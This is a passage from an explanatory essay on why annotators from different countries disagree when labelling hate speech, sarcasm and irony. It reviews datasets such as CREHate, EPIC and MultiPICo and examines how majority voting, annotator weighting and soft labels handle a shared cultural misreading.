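For *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), an outside company used three trained native speakers to label 5,000 Arabic memes. The annotators first decided whether a meme was hateful. If it was, they marked the type of attack, such as mocking or slurs. If it wasn't, they marked it as humour, sarcasm or other, and could choose more than one.

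| Decision | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Hateful or not | 0.91 |
| Type of attack | 0.75 |
| Humour, sarcasm or other | 0.67 |

The 0.91 is very high for hate speech. Within each country in Multi3Hate, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.39 and 0.47. The two measures aren't identical, and Multi3Hate deliberately included contentious memes, but the instructions probably explain much of the difference. Kmainasi and colleagues trained their annotators over several rounds and set rules for difficult cases. One rule was that an insult, however rude, is not hateful unless it targets a protected group. Detailed guidelines also raised agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

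The same three people, with the same training, agreed less on whether a harmless meme was humour or sarcasm, perhaps because the definitions overlap. The guidelines describe humour as content meant to amuse and sarcasm as irony "used for humorous effect", so most sarcastic memes should qualify as both. But only 81 memes, under 3% of the harmless ones, have both labels. The annotators seem to have treated the two categories as alternatives, and they didn't always choose the same one.

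In one meme, a mother asks her son what is wrong with him, and he replies that everyone except him talks to a sweetheart on the phone. The gold label is sarcasm, but humour would fit just as well, since the son seems to mean what he says. Two annotators can understand this meme equally well and still disagree about the label, so a low kappa for humour and sarcasm doesn't by itself show that anyone missed a joke.

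The high kappa for hatefulness doesn't show that all three annotators understood the memes, since they may have missed the same insults. Kmainasi and colleagues don't give the annotators' countries or dialects, so we can't tell which memes were foreign to them.

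## Is it culture, or do people simply differ?

Two groups of annotators will label some items differently even if everyone comes from the same town. Before we attribute a difference between countries to culture, we need to know how much the groups would have differed anyway.

Suppose that 60% of people in every country would call a certain post hateful. If we pick five people at random from one country, there is a 68% chance that most of them will call it hateful. If we pick five from each of two countries, their majority labels will match only 57% of the time, even though opinion is split the same way in both countries. If 90% of people would call the post hateful, the majority labels will match 98% of the time. Expected agreement therefore depends on how contentious the items are, so a figure such as 75% agreement means little on its own.

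Bui and colleagues compared national groups of annotators with random groups on the same memes. If the national groups agree with each other less than the random groups do, something that differs between the countries is affecting the labels. In their study, that could have been language, since each country's captions were in a different language.

### Hate speech in five English-speaking countries

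Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had people from five countries label the same English posts. Their dataset, CREHate, has 1,580 posts and 1,061 annotators from Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, the United States and South Africa. Five people from each country labelled each post as hate or not, and the majority decided that country's label. As a baseline, the team repeatedly drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 votes.

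| Groups compared | Same majority label |
|---|---|
| Australia and United Kingdom | 83.7% |
| Random groups | 81% |
| Average of the ten pairs of countries | 78.8% |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% |

Separating people by country lowered agreement by about two percentage points on average, and by seven for Singapore and South Africa. Australians and Britons agreed more than the random groups did, presumably because each random group mixed people from all five countries.

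All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts, but most of this disagreement would remain if nationality made no difference. Five random groups with 81% pairwise agreement would be unanimous on about 61% of the posts, assuming their disagreements were split between four-to-one and three-to-two in the same proportions as the countries'.

The gap for Singapore and South Africa is harder to dismiss. Agreement between random groups had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, and agreement between these two countries was more than eight standard deviations below the average, too far to be explained by luck in drawing the groups. But comparing the countries also means comparing recruiting platforms and age groups. Lee and colleagues recruited the Singaporeans through a company called Tictag, the Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and everyone else through Prolific. About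 60% of the Singaporeans and 73% of the South Africans were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans.

Singaporeans and South Africans also agreed least among themselves, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.344 and 0.351, compared with 0.462 for the Americans. When five people disagree a lot, their majority label depends heavily on who the five are, so two such majorities will often differ even when both groups come from the same culture. A better baseline for this pair would include a second group of Singaporeans, which would require ten Singaporean votes per post instead of five.

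The random baseline also leaves out one source of chance. Lee and colleagues drew new groups for every post, so an unusually strict annotator could not affect the same group on every post. In the real data, 103 Singaporeans supplied all of their country's labels, about 77 each, so a few strict people could have shifted many of those labels. The 0.8 points is therefore probably too small, though not by enough to explain a gap of seven points.

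Countries further apart on an index of cultural distance tended to agree less (a correlation of −0.66, p = 0.039). The index compares national norms and values, so the correlation doesn't show whether annotators lacked knowledge. The p-value is also too low if it was calculated as though the ten pairs were independent, since each country appears in four of them.

### Do local posts divide countries more?

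If missing cultural knowledge matters, annotators from different countries should disagree most about posts that depend on local references. The CREHate dataset allows a rough test of this. Lee and colleagues took 980 posts from an existing, mainly American collection and added 600 from Reddit and YouTube, 150 each from Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa. They found the added posts by searching for groups and slurs that local people had suggested.

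On average, two countries agreed on 80.5% of the mainly American posts and 76.2% of the local ones. Some labels also look like comprehension errors. In one American post, the question is why "they" planted trees in Harlem and the answer is "For free public transit." The joke likens Black people to monkeys, but readers need to know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York to understand it. Of the five countries, only South Africa did not label it as hate. Different values are unlikely to explain this, because 77% of the South African annotators were Black. Similarly, three countries labelled a post containing "abbos", an Australian slur for Aboriginal people, as hate, but Singapore and the United States did not.

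The comparison between the two sets of posts is weaker than these examples. To select the local posts, Lee and colleagues showed each candidate to two people from its country of origin, then chose equal numbers of posts with zero, one and two votes for hate. The two readers had therefore disagreed on a third of the posts chosen. Random groups would probably have agreed less on such posts too, but Lee and colleagues calculated the random baseline for the whole dataset.

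Labels from the different countries also matched more often on the Singaporean and South African posts (about 78% each) than on the Australian and British ones (73% and 75%). This is the reverse of what we might expect, since Singapore and South Africa are the two countries outside the traditional Anglo-American group. One possible reason is that outsiders who miss an insult all choose "non-hate" and so agree with one another. The "hate" labels did overlap slightly less on the Singaporean and South African posts (average F1 scores of 0.66) than on the Australian and British ones (0.69).

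Annotators could also answer "I don't know", but they did so for only about 3 to 7% of the labels. As with the Cologne meme, this doesn't show that they understood the rest.

### Was sarcasm to blame?

Annotators from at least one country disagreed with those from the others on 692 posts. Lee and colleagues sampled 400 of these posts, and two of the researchers judged why each had caused disagreement. Sarcasm was the most common reason they gave, followed by annotators' personal bias on divisive topics.

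The two authors give "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?" as an example of sarcasm. They didn't ask the annotators how they had read the posts, so they couldn't tell who had missed the joke and who had got it but disagreed about whether it was hateful. Before discussing the posts, the two authors agreed only moderately about the reasons for the disagreements (kappa 0.556).

The researchers coded only posts on which annotators from different countries disagreed. To show that sarcasm causes disagreement, they would also have to show that it is less common in posts on which those annotators agreed. Random groups also disagree on 19% of the posts, so some of the sarcastic posts would have divided annotators regardless of country.

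### Irony and the majority

Hate speech is an indirect test of whether people recognise jokes. In *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues asked about irony directly. They collected 3,000 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit, each a post and a reply, with 600 each from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 74 annotators came from the same five countries, and about five of them judged whether each reply was ironic. On two-thirds of the exchanges, at least one annotator disagreed with the others.

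Frenda and colleagues measured how well each annotator matched the majority label. The average kappa was 0.413 for Indian annotators and 0.500 for Irish ones, with only 15 annotators from each country, and the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). The study's five countries form ten pairs, and the team probably picked out the pair with the widest gap, in which case the p-value overstates how surprising the gap is. Asian annotators also matched the majority less than White ones (0.414 against 0.493, p = 0.026), but the 15 Indians probably made up most of the 18 Asians, so this result adds little independent evidence.

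A low kappa here, meaning low agreement between annotators, doesn't mean that the Indian annotators misread the irony. An Indian annotator who gets a local joke can be outvoted by outsiders who miss it.

Prolific had no annotators living in India, so the EPIC team recruited Indian nationals living elsewhere. They may know British or American humour better than the people in India who labelled GoEmotions, in which case the EPIC figures could understate the difference between the countries.

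### Four votes on a curse

*MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) extended the project to nine languages and 18,778 exchanges. Its English part is evidently the EPIC data, with the same number of annotators and one exchange fewer, so it isn't an independent check on EPIC. The paper adds a comparison with random groups, using a polarisation index that Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021) explain with worked examples in *Whose Opinions Matter?*.

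The index starts from how strongly a set of votes agrees. We take the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the votes are from an even split, and divide it by the number of votes. For a choice between "ironic" and "not ironic", this simplifies to

a = ((ironic votes − not ironic votes) / all votes)²

Four votes to none gives an agreement of 1, three to one gives 0.25, and two to two gives 0. The polarisation of an exchange is then

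P = (average agreement within the groups) × (1 − agreement among all the votes)

P is high when people agree within their own group but the groups disagree. In one exchange, someone writes "Curse Zeus for making me a mortal" and gets a reply that begins "Damn you Zeus!" Two women labelled the reply not ironic and two men labelled it ironic. Agreement is 1 within each group and 0 among all four people, so P = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

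(Both papers print a formula that subtracts the chi-squared term from 1, which turns agreement into disagreement. With that formula, the Zeus exchange would have a polarisation of 0, whereas Casola and colleagues give it as 1. The version above reproduces their example and those of Akhtar and colleagues.)

Now suppose we ignore gender and divide the same four people into pairs at random. There are three possible divisions. One puts the two women together and gives P = 1. The other two put a woman with a man in each pair, so each pair is split and P = 0. The average is therefore 1/3, even though we formed the pairs by chance. We can't interpret a polarisation above zero without comparing it with the value for random groups.

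Like other comparisons of groups' labels, the index can't separate opinion from ignorance.

### Why nationality looks so weak

For each personal characteristic, Casola and colleagues compared the average polarisation between real groups with that between random groups of the same sizes. These are the results for English.

| Annotators grouped by | Real groups | Random groups | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
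| Nationality | 0.26 | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| Gender | 0.22 | 0.20 | 12.4% |
| Generation | 0.25 | 0.21 | 16.9% |
| Ethnicity | 0.25 | 0.21 | 21.5% |

At face value, a person's generation matters about four times as much as their nationality. But the index has trouble detecting an effect of nationality here, because each exchange has only five votes and there are five countries. Many countries contribute only one vote to an exchange, and some contribute none. Frenda, Lo and colleagues report the same problem for demographic groups in EPIC generally in *Does Anyone see the Irony here?*. A group with one vote can't contain any disagreement, so the formula gives it an agreement of 1. If each of the five votes comes from a different country, every group has an agreement of 1 whether we form the groups by nationality or at random. The two polarisation values are then identical, however much the countries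 differ.

The other languages fit this explanation. Nationality raised polarisation by 19.5% in French and 13.9% in Portuguese, where each language's annotators came from two countries and each country usually had more than one vote. The increase was 3.7% in German, with three countries, and 4.0% in Spanish, with five. France and Canada may simply differ more in their sense of irony than Spain and Mexico do. But the English figure of 4.1% is poor evidence that nationality hardly matters. Some of nationality's effect may also appear under ethnicity, since most of the Asian annotators were probably Indian.

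Five votes are generally too few for this kind of analysis. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) studied labels for toxicity and hate speech, also using random groups as a baseline. In two datasets with about five votes per comment, they tried every possible group of three or more annotators and still found comments on which every group was divided. No characteristic, known or unknown, could account for all of the disagreement among those annotators. They estimate that reliably attributing polarisation to groups requires up to 20 votes per item.

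### Indian readers and Indian irony

Casola and colleagues also looked at whether annotators disagree with other annotators most on texts from their own country. For each nationality, they measured the polarisation between its annotators and everyone else on the exchanges that its annotators had mostly labelled ironic.

The clearest result is for India. Polarisation between Indian annotators and the rest was 0.50 on Indian exchanges, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 on exchanges from the other four countries. We would expect this if Indian readers recognise local irony that others miss.

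Indian exchanges also divided the other nationalities, though, with values from 0.32 to 0.46. On average, those values were about 0.05 higher than on the other exchanges. With the same increase, the Indian annotators' value would have been about 0.42 instead of 0.50. The remaining 0.08 or so could reflect a special link between Indian readers and Indian texts, but we can't say whether it is more than chance, because Casola and colleagues give no random baseline for this analysis. The 0.50 may also be based on fewer than a hundred exchanges, since Indian annotators labelled only 338 exchanges from all five countries ironic in the part of EPIC that Frenda, Lo and colleagues used for training.

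India was also atypical. The published figures cover 17 nationalities across English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. Only six differed most from everyone else on texts from their own country, and chance would produce about five. Australians and Spaniards differed least on texts from their own countries.

Annotators' nationality doesn't guarantee them special insight into everything written in their country, and much of the irony in a national subreddit would make sense to anyone. People of one nationality also agree about some kinds of irony more than others. *Towards a Perspectivist Understanding of Irony through Rhetorical Figures* (Balestrucci, Oliverio and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement in the Italian part of MultiPICo depended partly on which rhetorical figure the writer had used.

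### Group averages and individual people

Predicting an annotator's behaviour from their country's average is an example of what researchers call the ecological fallacy. Many Indian annotators can still match the majority better than many Irish ones.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much group membership helps to predict individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States and trained a model to predict each person's answers. They then added components to the model for the annotator's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people between the groups, so that the "women" group was a random mixture. The model did no better with the real groups than with the shuffled ones. For women's labels, for example, the average F1 was 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4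 with the shuffled ones.

Groups may still matter despite this result. The model had already learned from each person's other labels, which may contain the same information that their age or gender would have added. The experiment also couldn't test the effect of nationality, because all the annotators lived in the United States. Finally, judging toxicity depends less on knowing a particular reference than understanding a joke does.

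*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) provides a similar test for irony, with MultiPICo's annotators. Its system used an annotator's demographic details and about 16 of their earlier labels to predict whether they would call a reply ironic.

| Information about the annotator | Share of wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Earlier labels and demographic details | 28.9% |
| Earlier labels only | 29.5% |
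| Demographic details and one earlier label | 30.5% |
| None (always predict the commonest label) | 31.6% |

Nationality, age, gender and the other profile details together reduced error by only 0.6 percentage points, and the additional earlier labels reduced it by 1.6. The full system was only 2.7 points better than always predicting "not ironic". An annotator's profile and a handful of their past answers therefore leave unexplained most of why one person sees irony where another doesn't.

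Some evidence does point to culture. In the competition that Sorensen and Choi won, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped its model more than other demographic details did, though it warned against relying on them. Two of that team's four datasets had only four annotators each, and in a group that small, nationality can come close to identifying the individual.

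### Passports and local knowledge

A small average difference can hide serious misreadings of particular items, as in the studies of sarcasm. If two countries agreed on ordinary posts as often as random groups do, but always disagreed on posts that need local knowledge, such posts would need to be only 2.7% of CREHate to produce the average gap between countries, and 8.6% to produce the gap between Singapore and South Africa.

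Some evidence suggests that the effect of nationality is concentrated in such posts, but it is not strong. Individual examples support this, as do the Indian annotators' results on Indian irony. Agreement was also lower on CREHate's local posts, but the way the team selected those posts could have caused that.

Nationality is also a crude measure of what people know. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they used it as a starting point and that Singapore, for example, has Chinese, Malay and Indian communities that may read the same post differently. EPIC would count both an Indian who has lived in London for ten years and one who arrived last month as Indian. The insiders for the comment about West Ham's strikers are people who follow English football, wherever they live.

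Researchers could test this more directly by asking annotators, after they label a post, whether they recognised the person, place or word it depends on. They could then compare those who did with those who didn't, both within each country and between countries. If South Africans who knew Harlem labelled the joke as Americans did, and Americans who didn't know Harlem missed it, the difference would be explained by knowledge, and nationality would matter only because it predicted who was likely to have that knowledge.

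## Can more annotators or better averaging remove the error?

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to have several people label each text and take the majority answer. This works well against lapses of attention, because different people have them on different texts. But if most annotators lack the same piece of knowledge, extra votes make the wrong label more likely. Few projects ask annotators what they recognised in a text.

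### When the majority is right

Suppose that five annotators decide whether a text is sarcastic, that each is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right, so its accuracy is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.8, this gives 0.20 + 0.41 + 0.33 = 0.94. If p is 0.4, it gives 0.23 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.32, which is worse than a single annotator. More votes bring the majority's accuracy closer to 1 when p is above 0.5 and closer to 0 when p is below 0.5. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785, with juries in mind.

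Outsiders can be right only 40% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because when they miss a joke they are misreading it rather than guessing. Someone who has never heard of Accrington takes praise of its weather at face value, and so will most others who haven't.

Suppose 90% of a dataset is ordinary texts, which each annotator labels correctly with probability 0.8. The other 10% depend on local knowledge, and each annotator labels these correctly with probability 0.4.

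| Votes per text | Accuracy, ordinary texts | Accuracy, local texts | Accuracy, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 88% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 15% | 92% |

Going from one vote to five raises overall accuracy by 12 points but lowers accuracy on the local texts. Anyone who checks only the overall figure will miss this decline and think the extra votes were worth the money. With 25 votes, nearly all of the remaining errors are in the local texts, and the labels will repeat the same mistake throughout a model's training data.

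The 40% has to hold for each local text, not just on average. If 80% of annotators understood half of the local texts and nobody understood the other half, the average would still be 40%, but five votes would raise it to 47%, because voting would correct most of the errors in the first half and none in the second. A project can't tell whether extra votes will help unless it knows how many of its annotators understand each text, which is usually what it is trying to find out.

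### Votes that aren't independent

People with the same background tend to miss the same jokes, so their votes carry less information than their number suggests. If each vote has variance v and any two votes have correlation r, the average of n votes has variance

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of n votes with pairwise correlation r has the same variance as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, which we can call the effective number. At a correlation of 0.5, five votes have an effective number of about 1.7. A hundred votes have an effective number just under two, and adding more can't raise it above two.

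The two Indian linguists who relabelled American tweets for Joshi and colleagues give a rough idea of r. Each contradicted the American label on about 20% of the tweets, and both did on about 13%, so the correlation is about (0.13 − 0.2²) / (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.56. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the American labels or from tweets that would puzzle anyone.

Correlation between annotators' errors also reduces the benefit of voting on ordinary texts. Suppose five annotators all give the same answer on a random half of the texts and decide independently on the rest, so that the correlation is 0.5. If each is right 80% of the time on both halves, the majority is right on 87% of the texts, compared with 94% if they always decided independently.

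### Giving reliable annotators more weight

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to weight annotators by their reliability without knowing the right answers. A simple version works like this:

1. Take the majority label of each text as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy by comparing their labels with the provisional answers.
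3. Recalculate the answers, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the answers stop changing.

The full method estimates separate error rates for each true label, so it can distinguish annotators who miss sarcasm from those who see it where there is none. As Xu and Jurgens explain, it assumes that every text has a single hidden true label and treats disagreement as noise.

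Giving more weight to annotators who agree with the majority works well against workers who click at random, but it can penalise the one person who understands a text. Suppose an insider and four outsiders label 100 comments, 20 of which depend on a local reference that only the insider understands, and the outsiders misread all 20. On the other 80, each annotator makes four careless mistakes, never on the same comment as anyone else, so the majority is always right. The insider therefore agrees with the majority on 76 of the 100 comments and each outsider on 96, so the insider gets the lowest weight.

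| | Matches the majority | Is actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 76 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Each outsider | 96 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

The algorithm uses only the first column, so it rates the insider as the worst of the five annotators. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the best weight for a vote is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy. This gives 1.15 for an accuracy of 76% and 3.18 for 96%. On each local comment, the four outsiders now outweigh the insider by 12.7 to 1.15, or about eleven to one, instead of four to one. The new weights don't change the answers, so the algorithm stops.

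The outsiders would outvote the insider even if the method used the true accuracies. The insider's weight would be 3.18 and the outsiders' combined weight would be 4 × 1.15 = 4.61, because the method counts their four identical mistakes as four separate pieces of evidence. If it counted them as one, the insider would win by 3.18 to 1.15.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) found the same weakness when they simulated 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, labelling 500 items with five votes per item. On some items, the right answer differed between the two groups. As the share of such items grew, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods stayed accurate for the majority group but became less accurate for the minority.

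### How many workers does sarcasm need?

Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017), in *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, tested how many votes a sarcasm label needs. They started with 10,003 replies from online debates about topics such as evolution and gun control, each of which already had five to seven votes. They chose 100 replies that seemed clearly sarcastic, 100 that seemed clearly not, and 400 ambiguous ones. They collected 25 new votes on each from workers in the United States, without defining sarcasm for them.

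On the 200 clear replies, three votes matched the earlier label 82.5% of the time, and using 15 to 20 votes raised this by about five percentage points. On the ambiguous replies, three votes matched the label based on all 25 votes about 80% of the time, and ten matched it nearly 90% of the time. Swanson and colleagues recommend three votes in most cases and up to seven when the first few are divided. Dawid and Skene's method did no better than a simple majority vote.

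These figures show how quickly a crowd settles on an answer, not whether the answer is right, because the answers were always checked against another crowd's labels. If each annotator has a 40% chance of labelling a text correctly, the crowd will also settle on an answer, usually the wrong one.

One of the replies shows when extra votes help. It responded to a news story about a student who killed a suspected burglar with a samurai sword, and it began "Oh, if we only had the requisite absolute civilian gun bans" and ended "Huh Brady?" Brady is a name associated with American gun control. Only two of the first five annotators called the reply sarcastic, so a majority vote would have been wrong. With 25 votes, every method labelled it sarcastic. Most of the pool could evidently see the sarcasm, and the first five were unrepresentative by chance. A pool of workers in another country might have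 settled on the opposite answer.

In earlier work, members of the team counted a reply as sarcastic if just two annotators said so, reasoning that some people are better attuned to sarcasm than others. GoEmotions also requires only two votes. If each annotator has a 40% chance of spotting a local piece of sarcasm, requiring two votes out of five will catch it 66% of the time, compared with 32% for a majority. But if each annotator also sees sarcasm in 20% of sincere texts, the share of sincere texts labelled sarcastic rises from 6% to 26%. Since most texts are sincere, the two-vote rule could easily add more errors than it removes. In the earlier work, it labelled 1,406 of the debate replies as sarcastic, and another weighting method that Swanson and colleagues tried classed 1,125 of those as not sarcastic.

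### Keeping the proportions

Perspectivists, who want to preserve disagreement, would rather not pick a winner at all. The simplest way to do this is to train a model on soft labels, which record how the votes were split. If one annotator in five calls a text ironic, its soft label is 0.2 ironic and 0.8 not ironic. During training, the model pays a penalty that depends on its own estimate m of the probability of irony:

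penalty = −(0.2 × ln m + 0.8 × ln(1 − m))

An estimate of 1% gives a loss of 0.93, and an estimate of 20% gives 0.50, the lowest possible. With the majority label "not ironic", the same two estimates would give losses of 0.01 and 0.22, so training would push the model towards an estimate that leaves out the dissenting vote.

*Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on EPIC, the irony corpus with annotators from five countries, using two language models of an older type, BERT and RoBERTa. In the table, divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators' split, with 0 for a perfect match. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for ironic and non-ironic texts.

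| Model and labels | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Divergence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, majority | 79.1% | 66.8 | 0.655 | 97.9% |
| RoBERTa, soft | 74.4% | 69.4 | 0.134 | 89.4% |
| BERT, majority | 70.9% | 56.8 | 0.548 | 93.6% |
| BERT, soft | 74.2% | 61.0 | 0.095 | 77.6% |

Soft labels brought the models' predictions much closer to the split among annotators, as intended, and also improved macro-F1. Accuracy rose for one model and fell for the other. About 75% of the exchanges are labelled not ironic, so always giving that answer would be as accurate as either soft-label model. The models' lower confidence is not a defect if the annotators were divided.

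A soft label of 0.2 on a missed joke doesn't show why one annotator disagreed with the rest. That person may have been the only one who knew the reference, or may have pressed the wrong button, and the model trains on the same number in either case.

### A model of each annotator

Researchers train models to predict each annotator's labels so that they can keep track of who dissented. One common design turns the text into a list of numbers and passes it to a separate output layer for each annotator, but a layer gets little training if its annotator labelled only a few texts. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each annotator a list of numbers, adds it to the text's list, and uses one output layer for all annotators. Training moves two annotators' lists closer together when they give the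 same text the same label, and further apart when they give it different labels.

Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, use a small network that generates a set of adjustments to the main model for each annotator. This requires about 5.6 million trainable values instead of 125 million. All of these designs have been tried on EPIC:

| Model | F1, averaged over annotators | F1, all votes together |
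|---|---|---|
| One majority label for everyone | 58.6 | 60.2 |
| Separate output layers | 57.3 | 66.8 |
| Numbers added for each annotator | 59.7 | 66.2 |
| Generated adjustments | 53.2 | 65.1 |

All three annotator models do better than the majority model on the pooled votes, but when every annotator counts equally, only one does better, by about a point. This is probably because the models mainly learn how readily each person labels a text "ironic", which also varied among the annotators of *Yor-Sarc*. That helps predict who will use the label often, but not which texts they will apply it to.

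These models are less likely to learn what an annotator knows. The generated-adjustments model had about 96 training labels per annotator. It could learn that an annotator follows English football only if those labels covered several football jokes that the annotator understood and others missed.

### The 2025 competition

The third Learning with Disagreements competition, in 2025, tested both approaches on irony and sarcasm. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 15 teams took part. One task was to predict the distribution of votes on each text, and the other was to predict individual votes. The irony data came from MultiPICo, and the sarcasm data from Jang and Frassinelli's collection of replies to imagined situations, rated from 1 to 6.

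The winning system, by Sorensen and Choi, prompted a language model with as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit. The runner-up, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave GPT-4o ten of an annotator's past labels as examples and asked it to label a new text as that person would. The system repeated this for every annotator of the text and added up the predicted votes to get a soft label. The table converts the published scores into plainer units.

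| System | Irony: error in predicted share of "ironic" votes | Irony: individual votes predicted wrongly | Sarcasm: average error per rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 21 points | 28.9% | 0.8 |
| Runner-up | 23 points | 30.0% | 0.9 |
| Always the commonest answer | 26 points | 31.6% | 1.2 |
| Random answers | 34 points | 49.9% | 1.8 |

On individual irony votes, only the winner was significantly better than always answering "not ironic". The gains on sarcasm were larger, but the sarcasm data includes a description of each situation, so readers need little outside knowledge to understand the replies.

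The runner-up's typical mistake was to predict that everyone would agree on a text that looked straightforward but had divided the annotators. In one exchange, somebody recalls the days of annas and paise, when a silver rupee was worth a day's salary, and gets the reply "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators called the reply ironic. The team says the post gives no obvious reason for an ironic reply.

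Newer models have since outperformed those used in the competition, but a more recent comparison suggests a more general difficulty. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found larger errors for people who often disagreed with other annotators. The number of texts a person had labelled made no significant difference. The comparison left out MultiPICo and the sarcasm ratings, because their texts come in pairs, and didn't use language models to predict the votes directly.

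This is discouraging for a lone insider, who may disagree with the other annotators because they understand more. But someone who answers at random also disagrees with everyone, and no algorithm could predict their votes. The study can't distinguish lone insiders from random answerers, so it doesn't prove that the algorithms fail insiders.

### A model for each group

If one person's votes are too few to learn from, a developer can pool the votes of people who may share their knowledge. Frenda and colleagues did this with EPIC, grouping annotators by country, gender or generation. They took the majority vote within each group, discarded ties, and trained a separate BERT model on each group's labels. They tested each model on its own group's labels and on 553 exchanges with majority labels from all the annotators. These are the F1 scores for the national models.

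| Trained on labels from | Tested on everyone's labels | Tested on own group's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.681 | – |
| Ireland | 0.535 | 0.521 |
| United States | 0.516 | 0.461 |
| United Kingdom | 0.507 | 0.533 |
| Australia | 0.497 | 0.435 |
| India | 0.466 | 0.432 |

If the national models had learned national readings of irony, we would expect them to do better on their own group's labels, but only the British one did. Frenda and colleagues emphasise that the national models were more confident than the one trained on everyone's labels, and that most were more precise about irony on their own group's labels. But a more confident model isn't necessarily more accurate: on everyone's labels, the Indian model was the second most confident of the five, after the Australian one, and had the lowest F1 score.

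The training data may explain much of this. The Indian model was trained on fewer than half as many exchanges as the general model, and with about one Indian vote per exchange, many of its "majority" labels were one person's opinion. If the F1 scores are averages over ironic and non-ironic texts, a model that always answered "not ironic" would score about 0.43 on everyone's labels, which would suggest that the Indian model learned very little. That would also explain why it agreed with the Australian model on 97% of the test exchanges. The British and Irish models agreed least, on 88%, which is hard to attribute to cultural distance.

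Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG, a method that estimates a separate right answer for each group while still discounting careless annotators. In their simulations, it recovered most of the minority's answers, but it needed many more votes per item when the minority was smaller. Five votes per item gave 92% accuracy on the minority's answers when 30% of annotators belonged to the minority, but even 15 votes were not enough to match that when only 10% did.

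When a cultural group is small, many items are never labelled by any of its members. If 10% of annotators belong to the group, five randomly assigned annotators will include no members 59% of the time, and fifteen will include none 21% of the time. If 30% belong to the group, five annotators will include none 17% of the time.

The simulations are also easier than real annotation because every attentive member of a group gives the group's right answer. In reality, many Americans have never heard of Terri Schiavo. On real data, with annotators grouped by age, gender, race or education, NUTMEG's labels produced better models of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

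### A joke that nobody got

All of these methods start from the votes. For example, no weighting of the five annotators will label the Suns comment as amusement, because none of them chose that label.

Models of annotators and groups can go slightly further, because they can predict how an insider would have labelled a text the insider never saw, but they first need that insider's labels on other texts. The model with generated adjustments identifies people only by number and can't make a prediction for anyone outside its training data, and the 2025 competition didn't test new annotators. NUTMEG can fill in an absent group's answer from how the group labelled other items where the remaining annotators voted as they did on this one. If the remaining annotators all took a joke literally, those other items will mostly be texts that really were literal, so NUTMEG will probably repeat their mistake.

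Hiring more annotators at random is a slow way to find someone who understands a joke. If 2% of the pool would understand it, a group of five will include at least one such person about 10% of the time, and a group of fifty about 64% of the time. Even if one annotator in fifty does understand the joke, averaging the votes gives that person's reading a soft label of 0.02, the same as a single misclick would produce.

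## What does a model learn from mistaken labels?

A model trained on "Can I speak to the Suns' manager?" with its gold label learns to label the comment as curiosity. One such mistake among tens of thousands of comments does little harm, and the labels on similar comments matter more. The model can learn to recognise the joke from those comments if annotators saw that the writers were imitating cross customers. If annotators nearly always took such questions literally, the model probably will too.

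### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

A very simple learner could label each new example of one kind of sarcastic text, such as praise for the weather in rainy towns, with the most common label among its training examples of that kind. If the mistakes in those labels are independent, going from five examples to 101 raises the chance that it learns the right answer from 68% to 98% when 40% of the labels are wrong, but lowers it from 32% to 2% when 60% are wrong. A misunderstanding shared by annotators can push the error rate above half, though careless clicking won't.

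Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved a much more general version. Let q be the true probability that a text with a certain wording is sarcastic, and e the probability that annotators reverse its label, whichever label is correct. The share of such texts with the label "sarcastic" is then

s = (1 − e)q + e(1 − q)

which we can rearrange as

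s − ½ = (1 − 2e)(q − ½)

If e is below one half, s and q fall on the same side of one half, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels. The error rate can differ from text to text as long as it stays below one half. Their theorem covers only this case, but the same equation shows that when e is above one half, s and q fall on opposite sides, so the best answer according to the labels is wrong.

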